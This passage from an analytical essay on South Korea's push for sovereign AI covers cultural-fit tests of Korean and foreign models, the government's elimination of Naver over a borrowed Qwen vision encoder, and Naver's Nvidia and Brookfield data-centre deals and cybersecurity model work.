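Chae and colleagues also asked three Korean raters to score longer answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote them. On questions about manners and customs, the raters scored GPT-4o higher than HyperCLOVA X for fitting Korean norms, 4.8 to 4.3. When the models continued a passage from a Korean novel, HyperCLOVA X scored higher on cultural fit, 4.7 to 4.3. With three raters and one passage, that second gap amounts to one extra point from one rater.

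None of this shows whether a Korean model is closer to Korean values. Values were the more serious part of Choi's case in January 2024, when she said that AI would influence how people think. There is some reason to doubt that a Korean model is closer, since Chae and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained only on Arabic text still showed Western biases. Koreans also disagree with one another, so there may be no single set of values for a model to match. A better test would compare a model's answers to a question, such as whether adult children should support their parents, with the range of answers Koreans give in surveys.

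### One sea with two names

A Korean model that writes only "East Sea" gives its users a single answer, which is what Choi warned about at Jeju. The standard tests don't discourage this. A multiple-choice question has one right answer, which in a Korean exam would be "East Sea", so a developer gains nothing on these tests by teaching its model to give both names and link to sources.

*North or South?* (2026), a study of how well models understand North Korea, asked each model to pick the answer that best fitted a South Korean or a North Korean perspective, taking account of each country's customs, ways of thinking and variety of the language. A similar test could check whether a model knows both Seoul's and Tokyo's views of the sea. But users have to know that another view exists before they can ask for it, so what a model writes when nobody has mentioned a dispute matters more.

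GPT-4's answer about Dokdo, which helped prompt the Korean push for sovereign models, acknowledged a dispute. Some of the demand for Korean AI is therefore demand for a model that gives only the Korean answer. That may be reasonable in a Seoul primary school, but it is very different from the diversity Choi described.

### What Koreans use

Naver's AI reaches many Koreans. On the February 2026 earnings call, Naver said that its AI Briefing summaries had reached 20% of search queries in 2025 and that it aimed to roughly double this by the end of 2026. It launched AI Tab, a conversational search service, on 25 June 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *Naver Posts Record-High Second-Quarter Revenue* that AI Tab had passed 10 million monthly users by early August. The Korea Times' July figure for ChatGPT's app was 16.46 million, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Naver supplied its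 own and ChatGPT's covers only the app. Many people presumably use both.

These numbers don't show that Naver's model has a better cultural fit. Naver decides which searches show an AI Briefing, so the 20% measures its roll-out, not users' preferences. AI Tab is part of a search engine that handles about two thirds of Korean searches, and it connects to Naver's shopping and booking services. Choi reported a click-through rate above 40% for shopping and local content in AI Tab, which suggests that people find the listings useful, but someone booking a restaurant may not care how much the model knows about Joseon festivals. Naver also runs some of its services on other developers' open models, so using Naver doesn't always mean using a Korean-built model.

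ChatGPT's popularity is also a poor measure, since people may want it for coding or English homework, though it does suggest that a foreign model can be useful to Koreans. A blind trial, in which Koreans put their own questions to both kinds of model without seeing the brand, would be more informative. The South Korean government included user testing in its competition for domestic models, but the testing wasn't blind, and Kan and colleagues suspect that the better-known companies may have benefited.

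## Whether Naver's approach makes Korea less dependent

The South Korean government set up its model competition to reduce dependence on foreign AI, and it eliminated Naver under its rule for deciding which models were independent. Naver has since turned to building large data centres with American chips and Canadian money.

### The government's test of independence

According to Digital Today, the Independent AI Foundation Model Project is meant to reduce the technological, cultural and economic security risks of relying on global AI models, and to make Korea one of the top three countries in AI. Its models are supposed to reach 95% of the performance of leading global ones. The government lends the competing teams AI chips and gives them data. The five teams in the first round were led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI, and the science ministry planned to narrow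 them to two by the end of 2026.

A team could earn up to 40 points on performance tests, 35 from a panel of ten outside experts and 25 from users. Its model also had to be independent, which the ministry's guidance defined as a domestic model whose developer had done everything from design to pre-training. An adapted foreign model didn't qualify, regardless of its score.

Besides assessing the engineering, the ministry required models to be free of outside licences that could limit Korea's control over them, and developers to be open about any borrowed code, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*.

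### Alibaba's encoder

Naver Cloud entered HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, a model that handles images as well as text. Its vision encoder, the part that turns images into numbers the language model can process, came from Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. After the teams presented their models in December 2025, critics pointed out the similarity to Qwen's encoder, and Naver confirmed that it had used it. Press accounts give the source as "Qwen 2.4", but Naver Cloud's technical report lists Qwen2.5-VL.

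On 15 January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud. Its model had passed the performance tests, unlike NC AI's. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that a team could use open-source technology but had to clear the weights completely and retrain with data it had secured itself. Naver had used existing weights, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026).

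In the question-and-answer session transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the ministry gave a slightly different reason, objecting that the encoder's weights were "frozen", meaning that Naver had left them unchanged while training the rest of the model. Naver's technical report contradicts this, stating that its engineers kept training the encoder throughout so that it would learn to recognise Korean landmarks and read Korean script. However, the ministry spoke of video and audio encoders, while the report describes a model for text and visual material, so the two may refer to different systems.

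The two reasons imply different rules. If a team only has to update borrowed weights, the model in Naver's report might qualify, but if it has to erase them and train from scratch, further training on Korean images isn't enough. Ryu's demand for cleared weights supports the stricter rule, and under that rule the decision was correct. But the ministry promised more detailed standards for the next round, with scores that would depend on how much of the training a team had done itself. It would have been better to publish them before the first round. The ministry said Naver hadn't asked about the encoder in advance, which could have helped its case.

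Naver defended its choice by saying that the encoder was proven and had been chosen for compatibility and efficiency, and that it had its own and could switch. It compared the encoder to an optic nerve, which carries signals to the brain but doesn't do the thinking. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shocked by Elimination from National AI Project* objects that an encoder also picks out which parts of an image matter, and reports that the one Naver used made up about 12% of the model's parameters.

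Neither the analogy nor the percentage shows much about dependence. Naver already had a copy of the encoder, so Alibaba couldn't switch it off. If Alibaba changed the licence for later versions, Naver could keep the old encoder or fit its own, which would probably take some retraining for the language model to work with it. Naver's engineers also adapted an open-source tokenizer from OpenAI and further trained a small Qwen model to judge which Korean documents were good enough to learn from. None of this gave OpenAI or Alibaba much power over the finished model.

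The ministry's better reason for its rule was that teams shouldn't be "free-riding on someone else's training experience." A country whose engineers have trained every part of a model can build the next one if foreign developers stop sharing theirs. So the rule makes sense as a way to build skills, even though this encoder posed little danger.

Choi said on an earnings call on 6 February that Naver accepted the decision, but "we do not believe the result reflects our technological competitiveness," according to The Investor. She didn't expect the decision to have much effect on Naver's sovereign AI strategy or its sales to businesses. She had grounds for the claim about competitiveness, since the model had passed the performance tests and Naver said it could make an encoder. But she didn't address the ministry's objection, which was about how Naver had built the model. At Jeju in 2024 she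 had herself praised Korea for building a large model "from scratch".

The ministry then reopened a place, but Naver declined to compete for it. NC AI and Kakao, which runs Korea's most popular messaging app, also stayed out. The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) reports that people in the industry doubted whether the criteria had been consistent and questioned how useful the winning models would be.

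### From models to data centres

In June 2026 Naver and Nvidia agreed to work together on AI models and to build AI factories, Nvidia's name for large data centres that train and run such models. In a press release the following month, NAVER (2026) said it was developing HyperCLOVA X models "to be based on" Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra open models, to which it would add its own data and training expertise.

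That is a much bigger step than borrowing an encoder. If Naver starts from Nemotron's weights, its main model will be an adapted American one, which the government's competition was designed to exclude. The wording could also mean that Naver will copy the design and train new weights. In *네이버, 엔비디아 기술로 AI 고도화* ("Naver upgrades its AI with Nvidia's technology") (김, 2026), an anonymous source in the Korean AI industry warned that the partnership could weaken Naver's ability to build models. The source added that the companies would need to settle who owned the resulting weights.

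The data centre plan is a 10-billion-dollar project at Naver's site in Sejong. Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, will put in up to 9 billion dollars, Nvidia 1 billion and Naver the rest. Nvidia's money buys shares in Naver itself. *엔비디아, 네이버 신주 인수대금 1조3412억원 납입⋯3대 주주로* (정, 2026) reports that Nvidia completed the purchase on 6 November, paying 1.34 trillion won and becoming the third-largest shareholder, ahead of Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin. Nvidia got 4.13% of the company instead of the planned 4.5% because the share price was fixed in won and the dollar had weakened against the won, so a billion dollars bought fewer shares.

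김 (2026), in *네이버 브룩필드와 90억 달러 'AI 팩토리' 인프라 정식 계약* ("Naver signs formal 9-billion-dollar AI factory contract with Brookfield"), explains that Brookfield will own all of a new company that buys the chips and data centre capacity. Naver Cloud will pay that company to use them and sell the computing power to customers. Naver has guaranteed Naver Cloud's payments until as late as the end of 2034, up to 18.74 trillion won, or about one and a half times Naver's 2025 revenue. Naver says the guarantee is meant to build trust and isn't an actual expense, which is true as long as Naver Cloud can pay.

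On the August earnings call, Choi said the AI factory would open in 2027 with 55 megawatts of capacity (operators measure data centres by the electricity they can use). She expected 100 megawatts by the end of that year, 200 in 2028 and eventually a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). The Investor quotes her giving only commercial reasons. She expected demand for computing to keep growing even if models became more efficient, because people would use more AI as it got cheaper, and she said Naver already had the power, sites and partners that others would struggle to find.

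Choi announced the first customer on 12 November. *Naver clinches $1.5 bil. AI computing deal with US firm* (Lee, 2026) reports that an American company that runs AI models for others had signed a contract worth about 2 trillion won for 20 megawatts. Choi called it proof of "actual market demand". The contract is good evidence of that, but not that Koreans want sovereign AI. It also commits computing power equal to more than a third of the factory's opening capacity to a foreign company.

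Naver was in talks with more than ten other companies, and it has a strong reason to keep the machines in use, whoever the customers are. If all 200 megawatts sold at the price of the first contract, they would bring in about 20 trillion won, only a little more than Naver has guaranteed, although the contracts may cover different periods.

### What would count as independence

Lee Seong-yeop, a professor of technology management at Korea University, defended the ministry's decision. He told Digital Today that models meant for core national infrastructure must not carry a risk of technological dependence, though he thought the government might need to define independence more precisely. His position favors homegrown models, which would protect Korea if foreign developers stopped releasing theirs. Korea would give up some performance for this protection, since Ryu conceded that Korean models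 still trailed the best in the world.

Bae Sung-jun of Naver Cloud, who defines sovereign AI by control rather than origin, said in an October 2026 talk reported by 최 that people in Korea should decide where the data sits, which security rules apply, and who may change a service's price or features. These are Bae's words, not Choi's, but they describe what Naver is now doing much more accurately than "from scratch" does. They also suit Naver, which had by then lost the government's competition and agreed to work with Nvidia's models.

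I'm not aware of a prominent Korean figure who argues that the country should simply rent foreign AI.

 

Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor of big data at Kyung Hee University, makes the clearest case for using foreign models. He told Digital Today that "what matters is the rights relationship" and that Korea need not insist on building from scratch if it has the right to modify a model and run it independently. Adapting a good open model should cost far less than training a new one. Choi herself said in 2024 that general-purpose models were becoming commodities, which also supports Lee's argument.

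Renting a model is riskier than downloading one, because the owner can raise the price or end the service. Kakao accepted some of that risk when it announced a partnership with OpenAI in February 2025 and later put ChatGPT inside its messaging app. But Kakao had also applied to the government's competition, so it evidently saw a foreign model as an addition to Korean ones.

### A model for emergencies

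Relying on foreign models is hard to justify in cybersecurity. Jeon Eun-sook, who heads the security business at the IT company LG CNS, said people had asked why Korea should build a security model when it could use one like Mythos, from the American developer Anthropic. She answered that export controls on new models keep recurring and that Korea can't leave its cyber defences to other countries (남, 2026, *"해외 의존엔 한계"…LG CNS, '미토스급' 한국형 보안 AI 개발할 것*, "Relying on foreign AI has limits").

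LG CNS had planned to enter a state-backed project for a cybersecurity AI model with LG's own EXAONE. 최 (2026) reports in *막오른 '보안 특화 AI' 경쟁* ("The contest for security AI begins") that the company instead joined Naver Cloud's team on the day applications closed, bringing LG AI Research with it. SK Telecom and Upstage formed the rival team. The ministry chose Naver Cloud's team on 3 September 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026).

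The government is lending the 32 participating institutions 256 of Nvidia's B200 chips for ten months, the newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported. Naver is adding 4,000 chips of its own, worth about 200 billion won. Naver says it is doing this because Korea needs a model it can use in a national crisis without relying on foreign ones (장, 2026, *2000억 투입한 네이버*, "Naver puts in 200 billion won"). Naver hopes to sell security and defence services, but contributing 4,000 chips is still a serious commitment.

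The choice of Naver Cloud shows that the ministry objected in January to one model, not to the company, but it doesn't guarantee that the new model will be independent. If the team builds on EXAONE, it will start from models whose developer passed the January review. If it builds on a version of HyperCLOVA X derived from Nemotron, the same argument could start again.

### Who could cut Korea off

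The US government could stop Nvidia from selling new chips to Korea, and Nvidia could serve other customers first when chips are scarce. The chips already in Sejong would keep working, so the damage would come gradually, as they aged and competitors bought better ones. Naver expects its partnership with Nvidia to make supply more secure. It probably will in a shortage, because Nvidia now gains when Naver grows. The partnership wouldn't help against an export ban, and it ties Naver more closely to the supplier that Choi was uneasy about relying on in 2024.

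Brookfield can't easily withdraw money it has already spent on chips, but it owns the company that holds them. If Naver Cloud stopped paying and Naver couldn't honour the guarantee, what happened to the machines would depend on the contract. Naver has enough control over that company to count it as a subsidiary in its accounts, so Brookfield seems unlikely to interfere day to day. The greater danger is that the business does badly and Naver has to cut spending elsewhere, including on its own models.

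The model itself is safer from a sudden cut-off, because Naver holds the weights. If Alibaba or Nvidia stopped releasing new versions, Naver's own engineers could take over development, provided the company had kept enough people who knew how to train a large model. The Nemotron plan matters more than the encoder did because the less of its own pre-training Naver does, the harder it will be to start again.

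Naver is strongest on data because no foreign supplier can take away its archive of Korean posts and searches. Korean institutions can also withhold their own data from Naver. At a defence seminar in September 2026, Naver Cloud proposed to build a "semi-finished" model from public and unclassified material and complete it with secret data inside the military's closed network. *왜 네이버가 국방에?* ("Why is Naver in defence?") (최, 2026) reports that the armed forces would control both the data and the model. They would still need Naver for improvements, which it wants to sell by subscription, but Naver is at least subject to Korean law.

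Naver also has a good case on operation, since its own staff run its data centres. If a foreign cloud company left Korea, some customers could move to Naver, but only if it had room for them. Capacity promised to an American customer for several years may not be available to a Korean hospital in an emergency. Choi could reduce this risk by reserving part of the AI factory for Korean public services, or by securing the right to reclaim capacity in a crisis.

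In his October talk, Bae warned of a related risk in relying for national AI on "neoclouds", companies that buy large numbers of AI chips and rent them out. Their long contracts, large debts and dependence on a few customers could turn a business failure into a national one. Naver is a much broader company than a typical neocloud, and Choi says she wants a range of customers to limit this risk, but its AI factory has some of the same features. Bae proposed that the Korean state rent more computing from domestic providers, which would bring Naver revenue and give Korean institutions a firmer claim on the machines. The government has been moving slowly in that direction. By Bae's figures, it has shifted 42.4% of public information systems to the cloud, against a target of 100% by 2030, and the interior ministry's budget for the work fell from 178.6 billion won in 2022 to 65.2 billion in 2026.
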